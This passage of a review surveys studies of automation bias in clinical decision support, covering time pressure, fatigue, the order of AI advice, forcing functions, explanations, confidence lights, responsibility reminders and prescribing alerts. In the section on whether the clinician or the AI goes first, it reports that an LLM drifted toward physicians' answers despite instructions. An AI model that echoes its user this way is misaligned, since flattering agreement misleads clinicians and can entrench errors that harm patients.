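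The test of interruptions also left out cases in which a student never opened the drug reference, because interruptions came only while a student was reading it. This removed 36 of the 120 cases without decision support. The comparison therefore shows how interruption affects people who have already begun to check, but it can't show whether expecting to be called away deters clinicians from starting. A doctor called to another patient may also lack two advantages the students had, which were a screen displaying their half-finished orders when they returned and as much time as they wanted.

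### How much the students checked

The researchers published two more reports on the same experiment. The first, in 2018, examined whether students who experienced a heavier mental load made more errors. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), the 2018 report found that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower load than those who made none, but it found no such difference for commission errors.

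Mental load of this kind depends on effort as well as on the demands of the task, so the 2018 result doesn't necessarily refute the usual explanation. A student who opens no references and compares no contraindications has little mental load and misses the dangerous medicine. By the same measure, a doctor who clicks through 40 prescriptions without reading them might appear less loaded than a colleague who checks every one. The result fits the idea that people miss errors because they put in too little effort, but it doesn't show why they put in so little. A crowded clinic could still be one of the reasons.

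The 2019 report examined checking directly, using logs of when students opened the drug reference and how long they read it, but left out the interrupted cases. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no decision support, 26.6% with wrong support and 18.2% with correct support. The researchers randomly assigned which cases had support, so the support probably caused the drop. Some of that drop is a benefit, since students who receive a correct alert have less need to search. With wrong support, though, fewer students opened the page on the dangerous medicine than with no support, and those who didn't open the page were more likely to prescribe the medicine.

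Students also spent a smaller share of their time checking the reference in the long cases (19.5%) than in the short ones (33.6%), although the added difficulty did not increase errors. The long cases took about twice as long, with a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds against 2 minutes 45 seconds, so total reading time may hardly have changed. Multiplying the shares by the medians gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for the three medicines in a short case and 63 seconds for the eight in a long one, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. This estimate is rough because the medians include cases in which students read nothing, but it suggests that students spread about the same amount of checking over more medicines.

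Students often opened the right reference page and still made the wrong decision. Of those who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% followed the alert anyway. Students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine still missed the danger 46% of the time when the decision support was wrong and 35% of the time when they had none. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera relate this to "looking-but-not-seeing" in studies of aviation and process control, where people look at the information they need but fail to take it in.

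Students who avoided errors spent somewhat more of their time reading. When the support was wrong, those who resisted the false alert spent 29.7% of their time on the reference, compared with 23.6% for those who obeyed it. The researchers think it very likely that less checking caused more errors. But nobody assigned students to check more or less, and careful students may both read longer and reason better. For a clinic, the 45.9% figure is more worrying, because software can easily record that a clinician opened a page but not whether the clinician understood it.

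According to the 2019 report, the students had no time limit and no competing demands. They were also beginners, and their mistakes could not have harmed anyone. The experiment shows that decision support reduces checking even among people with time to spare, so automation bias can occur without a heavy workload. The experiment did not test the effect of time pressure.

### Time limits

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues did impose a time limit. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an estimate from a working AI system on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

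The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. In 38 of the 560 decisions with AI, about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. Of these, 19 came with the countdown and 19 without it, so the time limit had no visible effect on how often the experts followed the AI into an error.

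The countdown did affect how much weight experts gave the AI. Without it, an expert's final estimate depended more on their earlier solo estimate (a weight of 0.57) than on the AI's (0.41). With it, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. When experts followed the AI across the threshold, their estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Chance could account for that difference, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

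The AI still reduced error on average. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried experts with AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. However, no group judged the images twice without AI. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next on a task this imprecise, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

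A larger experiment outside medicine had a similar result. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

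Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% when they had seen them for ten. Most of these changes helped, and the system raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain in the two-second trials. Hua and colleagues note that participants were wrong more often at first in the two-second trials, and so had more reason to switch.

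When the system was wrong, the time limit made no statistically significant difference to how often people followed it. Wrong answers reduced accuracy by 44.4% in relative terms after a two-second view, 45.3% after five seconds and 31.1% after ten, which is consistent with the usual explanation that time pressure increases reliance. But each participant saw only two wrong answers at each time limit, too few to settle the question. Participants also could not look at the faces again once the system had answered, so the experiment measured how people weigh advice they cannot check, whereas a hurried doctor can still open the record.

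van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, studied the checking itself. Their 109 participants were mostly final-year medical students, along with 16 physicians and eight nurses. They answered 16 clinical questions from memory, and then answered them again with a search engine for medical papers and a limit of three, six or nine minutes of searching per question.

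| Time pressure participants reported | Correct from memory | Correct after searching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

The article's abstract gives the gains as 6% under high pressure and 32% under low pressure, which do not match these counts. In both sets of figures, searching helped far less when people felt short of time. They also abandoned correct answers more often and felt less confident.

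The researchers assigned the time limits at random but sorted the results by how much pressure participants reported. People struggling with a hard question would probably report too little time whatever the limit, so question difficulty may explain some of the difference. Even so, participants made the check, used up their time and gained little. This suggests that a hurried check can be worse than implied by the usual explanation, which is that busy clinicians skip the check. Even the shortest limit, three minutes, is more than half of a five-minute consultation.

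### Whether the advice comes first

Earlier experiments on time limits seem contradictory, with some finding more reliance on automated advice and others less. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two experiments that help to explain why. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more likely to change their minds and accept it.

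Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that time pressure made people stick with whichever came first, the recommendation or their own decision. The pathologists fit this pattern, since they saw the AI's estimate while judging the image and relied on it more under the countdown. The face-matching experiment fits less well, because participants answered first and still switched more often under pressure. This may be because Hua and colleagues limited how long participants could see the faces but did not hurry their final answer.

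None of the participants in the two earlier experiments were experts in the task, nor were those in a third, by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people selected medicines with and without time pressure. Under pressure, those who saw the AI's recommendation before deciding answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. This makes it harder to argue that clinicians should decide first, because a short-staffed clinic has reason to prefer the faster order.

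Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 practising clinicians, including surgeons and physicians, from six US healthcare organisations limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with AI summaries and recommendations than with no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Summaries alone brought no significant improvement, and neither kind of support made decisions slower. The experiment shows that AI advice can help hurried clinicians, but it cannot show whether hurry made them less critical of that advice, because everyone worked under a time limit.

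### Fatigue and queues

Tiredness is the only kind of strain that seems to have made people check more. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for finding faults, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When tired, participants were more careful with the aid and less prone to automation bias, but they did worse on a secondary task as a result.

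People who know they are impaired may compensate by protecting the task that matters most to them. An exhausted doctor might keep checking prescriptions but give up something else, such as explaining the treatment or writing full notes. An experiment that scores only the prescription would miss that loss. However, the laboratory participants were not treating patients and had to compensate for only one night, whereas a clinician in an understaffed service may be tired for months.

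Patient volume is the defining condition of an overstretched service, but the one researchers have tested least. A countdown limits the time for a single decision, whereas in a queue every minute a doctor spends checking keeps someone else waiting, and the doctor can choose where to save time. Rosbach and colleagues give this difference as a reason their countdown may not reproduce real pressure in pathology, which usually comes from the number of cases.

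The nearest test is a laboratory experiment from business research, reported in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), in which participants served arriving customers with help from an algorithm. Participants were more willing to use its advice when customers arrived quickly, and also when the algorithm was good. Those with the good algorithm made better recommendations than people with no algorithm, while those with the poor one did slightly worse. Advice saved time only when the load was heavy and the algorithm was good. In that group, people came to follow it almost by default in the later rounds, which is efficient until the algorithm makes a mistake. It is unknown whether clinicians would behave the same way with patients.

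Clinicians working without AI make more errors when their workload is heavier. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review for radiologists, cites an estimate that doubling their reading speed raises the risk of missing something by 25%. A fair test has to subtract the error rate without AI at the same workload before attributing the remaining errors to automation.

A tool can also change the workload. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics worked on cases with and without an AI system that displayed a patient's risk over time. They rated their mental workload about six points lower with it, on a scale of 0 to 100. The drop was similar for junior and senior clinicians but statistically significant only among the juniors. Junior clinicians used the system to structure and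 speed up their analysis, while senior ones spent extra time questioning and verifying its output. Clinicians can therefore use the time or effort a tool saves to check its output, but in a clinic with a queue they may well use it to see the next patient.

### Advice on the screen and warnings

A heavy workload could make clinicians accept more of one kind of advice and ignore more of another. This is probably because hurried people take the quickest way to finish, which depends on when the advice arrives.

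If the software suggests a painkiller before the doctor has chosen one, accepting it takes a click, while rejecting it means thinking of an alternative and entering it. If the software warns about an interaction with warfarin after the doctor has chosen ibuprofen and told the patient, the doctor can dismiss the warning with a click, but heeding it means reopening the decision, finding another drug and explaining the change. The same busy doctor might therefore accept a wrong suggestion and dismiss a correct warning. The order effect that Mastrianni and colleagues describe also suggests this, since hurried people would keep the software's suggestion in the first case and their own choice in the second.

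Obeying a warning was the easy option in the prescribing experiment, where most students obeyed even false ones. They could remove the medicine without choosing a replacement, but had to give a reason if they kept it, and no patient was waiting for a prescription. A clinic that copied that design would probably see clinicians obey more warnings, both right and wrong, than one where they can close a warning with a click.

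False alarms give clinicians another reason to discount warnings, because each one takes time to investigate. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who use software that flags bleeding in the brain, a third agreed that the extra time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey measured opinions, which were a poor guide to behaviour in Goddard's experiment. But radiologists who expect a false alarm whenever the AI disagrees with them are likely to give a real one less attention when the worklist is long.

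The lack of a warning is easier still to accept, since it requires no action. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that the AI had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. Scans labelled normal may be easier to read, and the researchers could not time radiologists who worked without AI. If the label itself shortens the reading, it frees time for suspicious scans, but radiologists also spend less time on scans with cancers that the AI has wrongly labelled normal.

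None of these studies gave the same clinicians both suggestions and warnings under light and heavy workloads, so the contrast between suggestions and warnings remains an inference. If it is correct, a single figure for "reliance under pressure" would be misleading, because clinicians in the same clinic could both follow more wrong suggestions and override more correct warnings.

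## Steps that make clinicians think before accepting advice

Making people think before they accept AI advice can stop them following some wrong suggestions, but they may also lose some of the benefit of right ones. In one influential experiment, members of the public chose ingredients for meals with AI advice. They followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time when they had to take a step that made them think first, compared with 64% when they did not, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Trials with physicians have since tested coloured confidence signals, the order in which doctor and AI give their opinions, and reminders of who is responsible for a diagnosis. All used written cases, with no patients waiting.

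### Forcing functions tested on the public

Medical researchers developed cognitive forcing functions to reduce diagnostic errors. Examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Forcing functions take effect at the moment of decision, unlike training, which clinicians have to remember to apply.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They started from the theory that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and seldom turn to slower analysis because it takes effort. On this view, people who use an AI tool form a general opinion of how good it is and follow its advice accordingly, without weighing each suggestion and the reasons for it. A forcing function should interrupt that habit.

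The 199 participants were US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Buçinca and colleagues chose a nutrition task because clinicians are hard and costly to recruit. For each question, participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it proposed replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrate, so a participant who looked carefully at the photograph could catch the mistake.

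Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion at once with a plain explanation, which listed four substitutes and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. One version of this design also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing functions used the same suggestions and explanations but held them back:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it. People who ask for advice may read it more carefully.
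- Decide first: participants gave an answer without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. A disagreement might make them curious about the AI's reasons.
- Wait: for 30 seconds, the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Participants might form their own view in the meantime and test the suggestion against it.

The table gives the results for the first part of the task, choosing which ingredient to replace.

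| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, participants given plain explanations were 41 percentage points less accurate than people working alone. The forcing functions narrowed that gap by 19 points. They helped less with the full decision, which also required choosing the best substitute. Only 9% of participants with forcing functions got both parts right, compared with 3% with plain explanations and 18% without AI. The share who followed the AI's wrong answer in full was 26% with forcing functions and 30% with plain explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

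Across all questions, participants with forcing functions were not significantly more accurate than those with plain explanations. This may be because they chose correctly less often when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of questions, the figures in the table imply that participants chose correctly on about 72% of the remaining questions with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing functions. A five-point loss on three-quarters of the questions would cancel most of a 19-point gain on the rest. This is a rough estimate, and the five-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, the same forcing functions would lower accuracy with any tool that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

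The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button that reveals the advice. Each might work differently in a clinic. During the wait, a doctor would probably talk to the patient or open another record, which saves time but defeats the purpose of the wait. A doctor who is running late may never press the button, and would then miss good advice as well as bad. Asking clinicians to decide first might add almost no work where they already type a diagnosis into the record, because the software could hold its advice until they have done so.

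### Who disliked the forcing functions

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the difference in average ratings was small. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 with plain explanations, 3.62 with forcing functions and 3.13 without AI. Trust averaged 3.91 with plain explanations and 3.72 with forcing functions. Neither difference between explanations and forcing functions was statistically significant. Participants did find the forcing functions more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 for plain explanations.

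The case for a trade-off rests more on correlations. Participants coped better with wrong suggestions when they trusted the system less, liked it less and found the task harder. Buçinca and colleagues take this to mean that effective designs are less acceptable, and expect users to resist them. But someone who notices that an AI is wrong a quarter of the time has good reason to trust it less and not want to use it again. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect the AI's errors rather than the added step.

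Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, and split them into two halves by score. In the higher-scoring half, forcing functions reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could be chance. The researchers warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who like hard thinking and people who don't.

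This difference is less certain than it sounds, because the researchers analysed higher and lower scorers separately. When the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to replace rose by 21 points among higher scorers and 17 among lower scorers, and both increases were significant. The two groups differed more clearly in their ratings. Higher scorers, whom the forcing functions seemed to help most, trusted them less than plain explanations (3.56 compared with 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44 compared with 3.75). Lower scorers rated the two about equally.

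Clinicians may resemble the higher scorers, since they have been through years of demanding study. They also have professional knowledge that the participants lacked, and their mistakes could harm a patient. Buçinca and colleagues are fairly confident that their results will carry over, because experts also rely on rules of thumb in critical decisions. There is some reason for caution, however, because they excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. The results therefore describe people who were paying at least some attention, whereas a clinic cannot exclude staff who click through without looking.

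### Explanations as the easier option

An explanation demands less of clinicians than a forcing function because it appears with the advice and they can ignore it. In theory, a clinician who sees that the AI's reasons are bad will reject its advice.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this theory with hospital clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). According to AuntMinnieEurope, the survey used nine written cases and ran in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, when regulatory guidance was calling for AI models to provide explanations. Clinicians saw predictions from standard AI models and from models with a systematic bias. The explanations marked the parts of the patient's images that the model had relied on.

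Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when clinicians saw standard AI predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions were biased, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. According to the University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which gave clinicians what they needed to catch the error.

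To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to look at the highlighted area, recognise what it is, realise that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then discount a prediction that may still seem plausible. Many may stop at the first stage and take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system works. That would fit Buçinca and colleagues' account of why explanations fail, and the experiment with CORA, in which dermatologists often followed wrong answers that a citation seemed to support. However, the survey did not measure which stage clinicians reached.

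Explanations can also add little when the advice is good. The 4.4-point gain in the survey came from predictions and explanations together, so the explanations may have contributed very little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that separated the two. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a prediction and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of even the larger gain.

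These results are consistent with Jackson and colleagues' finding that explanations have a mixed record. Explanations seem more likely to help clinicians who have already decided to check the advice than to prompt others to check it. Hurried clinicians are probably in the second group more often.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a remedy that tells physicians which recommendations to doubt, without delaying the advice. The same Lahore team had found in an earlier trial that flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. In the new test, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate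 and clinically significant errors.

Half of the trial's design was a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. When physicians in the treatment group opened the panel with a recommendation, they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions at the top and, below it, a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light next to the recommendation. The control group saw only the recommendation.

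According to the trial registration filed by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software sets the light from the mean rating. The light is red if the mean is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

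Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 90%, 80% and 70%, the mean is 80%, which is below that accuracy, and the light is red. If they rate it at 100%, 100% and 94%, the mean is 98% and the light is orange. Because a single rating below 100% prevents a green light, most recommendations might get an orange one, and clinic staff could stop noticing it.

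Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a good result for a design that requires no extra click or wait, although the wide interval means the true benefit could be very small. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that lists clinical trials, the scoring rules gave partial credit, as in the team's earlier trial, so the difference doesn't mean that 7.6% more patients would get the right diagnosis.

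The abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* combines all six cases in that single figure, so it doesn't show separately how the lights affected responses to wrong advice and to right advice. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. But the average would be nearly the same if scores rose by 20 points on those cases and fell by five on the others, which could happen if red and orange lights made physicians doubt good recommendations. Scores could also have risen on both kinds of case if green lights made physicians more willing to accept good advice.

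The difference matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, a 20-point gain on wrong advice and a five-point loss on right advice would lower the average score by 2.5 points. The abstract also does not report how long physicians took. Reading a coloured light takes a moment, but a red one helps only if the physician then spends longer on the case.

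The lights also depend on the rating models recognising bad recommendations. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, which may have made them easier for other models to detect. In practice, LLMs may share a mistake, for instance because they were trained on similar texts about diseases in rich countries. The light could then turn green next to wrong advice, and physicians who had learned to trust the light would be less likely to check the advice.

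### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

The decide-first design appeals to many researchers because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a habit called anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of decision and advice with 70 US physicians, almost all specialists in internal medicine. The physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator.

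In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the clinician-first group, physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own assessment, followed by a table showing where the two opinions agreed and differed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could discuss the case with the system before keeping or revising their answers. The AI-first group could also ask for the table.

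| | Conventional resources | Clinician first, then AI | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case with AI | – | 11 min 28 s | 10 min 31 s |

Clinicians scored higher with either order than with conventional resources. The researchers used the clinician-first group's initial answers as the measure of performance with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

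Deciding first therefore did not improve accuracy and took about a minute longer, although the time difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in the clinician-first group did not follow the procedure in every case. When Everett and colleagues left them out, the group's average time rose to 12 minutes 3 seconds, and the 92-second gap was statistically significant. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and making exclusions in only one group may have distorted it. Even so, a minute or more is a lot to add to a ten-minute consultation.

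These results do not settle whether deciding first protects clinicians from wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant any errors in the AI's advice. The AI alone scored at least as high as the physicians who used it, so whichever order made physicians follow it more closely would tend to produce higher scores. The trial of flawed recommendations in Pakistan had the opposite bias, because half the cases in its flawed-advice group came with wrong recommendations. A fair comparison of the two orders would need wrong advice at a realistic rate and a separate score for the cases that contained it.

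There was some harm in the clinician-first group, where the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the physician consulted the AI, though it rose in 52. Eleven of the 12 falls were of one point out of four. A clinic that shows the AI's advice first has no record of the doctor's own opinion, so it cannot tell whether the advice led the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

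The way the trial implemented the clinician-first order also had a weakness, because the LLM saw the physician's answers and drifted towards them, sometimes despite instructions to disregard them. Everett and colleagues compared the physicians' and the AI's answers in a sample of 58 cases. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had seen the physician's answers. Training rewards LLMs for answers that people like, which can make them agree too readily.

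If a doctor is wrong, a second opinion that repeats the first is of little use and may make the doctor more confident in the mistake. The drift may also explain part of the AI-first group's advantage, since that group received more independent advice. Designers could avoid the problem by having the software analyse the record before the clinician answers and hide the result until afterwards, so that the clinician's answer could not influence the analysis. This design might also be faster, because nobody would have to copy anything into a chat window.

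The AI also failed to display the collaborative table in 10% of clinician-first cases. Everett and colleagues found that the system could give different diagnoses to different physicians for the same case. A clinician who learns that the table sometimes fails to appear may stop expecting it, and could then mistake a missing comparison for agreement.

### Reminders of who is responsible

Reminding clinicians that they will be held responsible for the result is another way to make them think. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested several versions of this reminder with 96 licensed physicians on a Chinese research platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw advice and reasons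 from GPT-5.2, and could revise their diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it.

All the physicians therefore decided first. The groups differed only in the messages about responsibility that the software showed them at the start and before they confirmed an answer. One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, in which a reminder of accountability appeared specifically when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group had none of these arrangements.

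| Responsibility | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, perhaps because most already assumed they were. Accuracy was 9.6 points lower with shared responsibility, which could be due to chance, but the gap between how confident physicians were and how often they were right clearly widened. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may leave part of the thinking to the AI, though they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

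If timing explains the result, it matters in practice because clinicians can easily forget a general statement at the start of a session, whereas a reminder shown when they disagree with the AI comes when they have something specific to check. It also does not interrupt them when the two opinions match. However, the reminder will not appear when the clinician and the AI make the same error, and it works only if the clinician has entered an opinion for the software to compare.

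The trial had only 24 physicians in each group, and its reminders carried no real legal consequences. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than those in the other two groups, yet accuracy was lowest in one and highest in the other. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right or how many switches helped or harmed accuracy, so the trial doesn't show how similar amounts of switching led to such different results.

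The dynamic group's confidence score is also surprisingly good. If the researchers calculated the gap between confidence and accuracy case by case, as their definition implies, a score of 0.040 would mean that physicians were almost certain whenever they were right and had almost no confidence whenever they were wrong. If they compared each physician's average confidence with average accuracy, a physician could score well without knowing which diagnoses were wrong. Liu and Wu recorded their plans before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only later. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but advised readers to assess the claims about effectiveness carefully. A larger trial should repeat the experiment before any hospital relies on the results.

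### Frictional AI

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues use the term "frictional AI" for decision support designed to make an easy answer harder to accept. They propose software that presents arguments for two competing diagnoses, so that the clinician has to judge between them instead of approving one recommendation. They also propose showing similar past cases and leaving the diagnosis to the clinician.

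These ideas go further than most of the designs above because the clinician never receives a single answer to copy, and so cannot finish the task by agreeing. But two arguments will probably take longer to read than one, and a clinician who would have benefited from a correct recommendation must work out the answer instead. A persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis could also mislead someone who would have got the case right alone.

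The evidence for other kinds of friction may not support these proposals. Buçinca and colleagues tested delays and a button, and Everett and colleagues tested a table listing criticisms of both opinions, but in both experiments the AI still recommended one answer. A fair trial of competing arguments would compare them with an ordinary recommendation on the same cases and report the helpful switches, harmful switches and time taken with each.

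### What physicians said about the steps

Physicians in these trials showed no dislike of the added steps, contrary to what the findings of Buçinca and colleagues would suggest. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 98% of the clinician-first group and 96% of the AI-first group enjoyed working with the tool, and 95% and 96%, respectively, said they would use it in their daily job. In the responsibility trial, physicians who received reminders during disagreements reported less mental effort and better collaboration than the control group, and they were also the most accurate.

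A popular design is not necessarily effective either. Physicians who shared responsibility equally with the developers also reported less effort and better collaboration, but had the lowest accuracy of the four groups. Research on explanations often has the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a survey in which 97 clinicians rated a method that highlights parts of an image highly for clarity and trust, but a survey cannot show whether the highlighting helped them reject a wrong answer.

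The near-unanimous approval in the trial by Everett and colleagues is also weak evidence of what physicians thought of the step. Each physician used only one of the two orders, so none could say whether they would rather have seen the advice sooner. Their natural comparison was with having no AI. About 95% of both groups approved, which left little room for a difference to appear. The physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, received $100 or $199 for the hour, and may have been keener on such tools than their colleagues.

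A single session also can't show the effects of repetition. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes to try two designs, whereas a doctor with 30 patients a day would face the same step 150 times in a working week. With practice, the step could become quicker and less irritating, but the doctor could also start completing it without thinking. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue may weaken the effect of their reminders. The doctor would notice every delay but seldom learn that one had prevented an error, so the step could come to seem useless even if it worked.

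Participants had to use the tool as part of the study, so their behaviour could not show whether they had given up on it. The nearest evidence comes from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which six physicians, all from the group of 43 who had to decide first, did not always follow the procedure. One lapse was to paste in the case without their own answers. The six may have misunderstood the instructions rather than resisted them, but they had seen a live demonstration, could get help from a member of the research team, and had no patients waiting.

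## Alerts that interrupt and orders that are blocked

Clinicians override most of the prescribing alerts they see, often for reasons that reviewers later accept. Researchers have studied these alerts in working hospitals and clinics for more than 20 years, so the evidence shows how clinicians respond to an added step once it has become routine. Alerts that block an order are much harder to dismiss, but they can delay needed treatment.

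### From the order to the override

In the case of the painful knee, the doctor's order for ibuprofen triggers the alert. The software compares the new drug with the patient's list, finds warfarin and looks up the pair in a table of interactions. It displays a box that names the two drugs and the risk of bleeding. The doctor must cancel the ibuprofen, replace it or override the alert, sometimes giving a reason. After an override, the order goes ahead and the software records the response.

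An alert can fail at any of these stages. Even when the patient's drug list is complete, a doctor may overlook a serious warning if the same box lists four trivial ones. The override log is also a poor record of care, because it contains the same entry whether the doctor arranged an extra blood test or never read the warning.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interruptive alerts from passive notices, such as a line of text beside the order, which require no response. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes hard stops from soft stops, which let the clinician proceed after entering a reason.

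Most published studies report that alerts improve prescribing. Bell and colleagues found a benefit in 58 of 69 studies, but the randomised trials, which are more rigorous, found one less often (8 of 13) than the studies that followed prescribing over time or compared it before and after the alerts began (50 of 56). Most of those 56 studies did not allow for seasonal changes in prescribing. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays.

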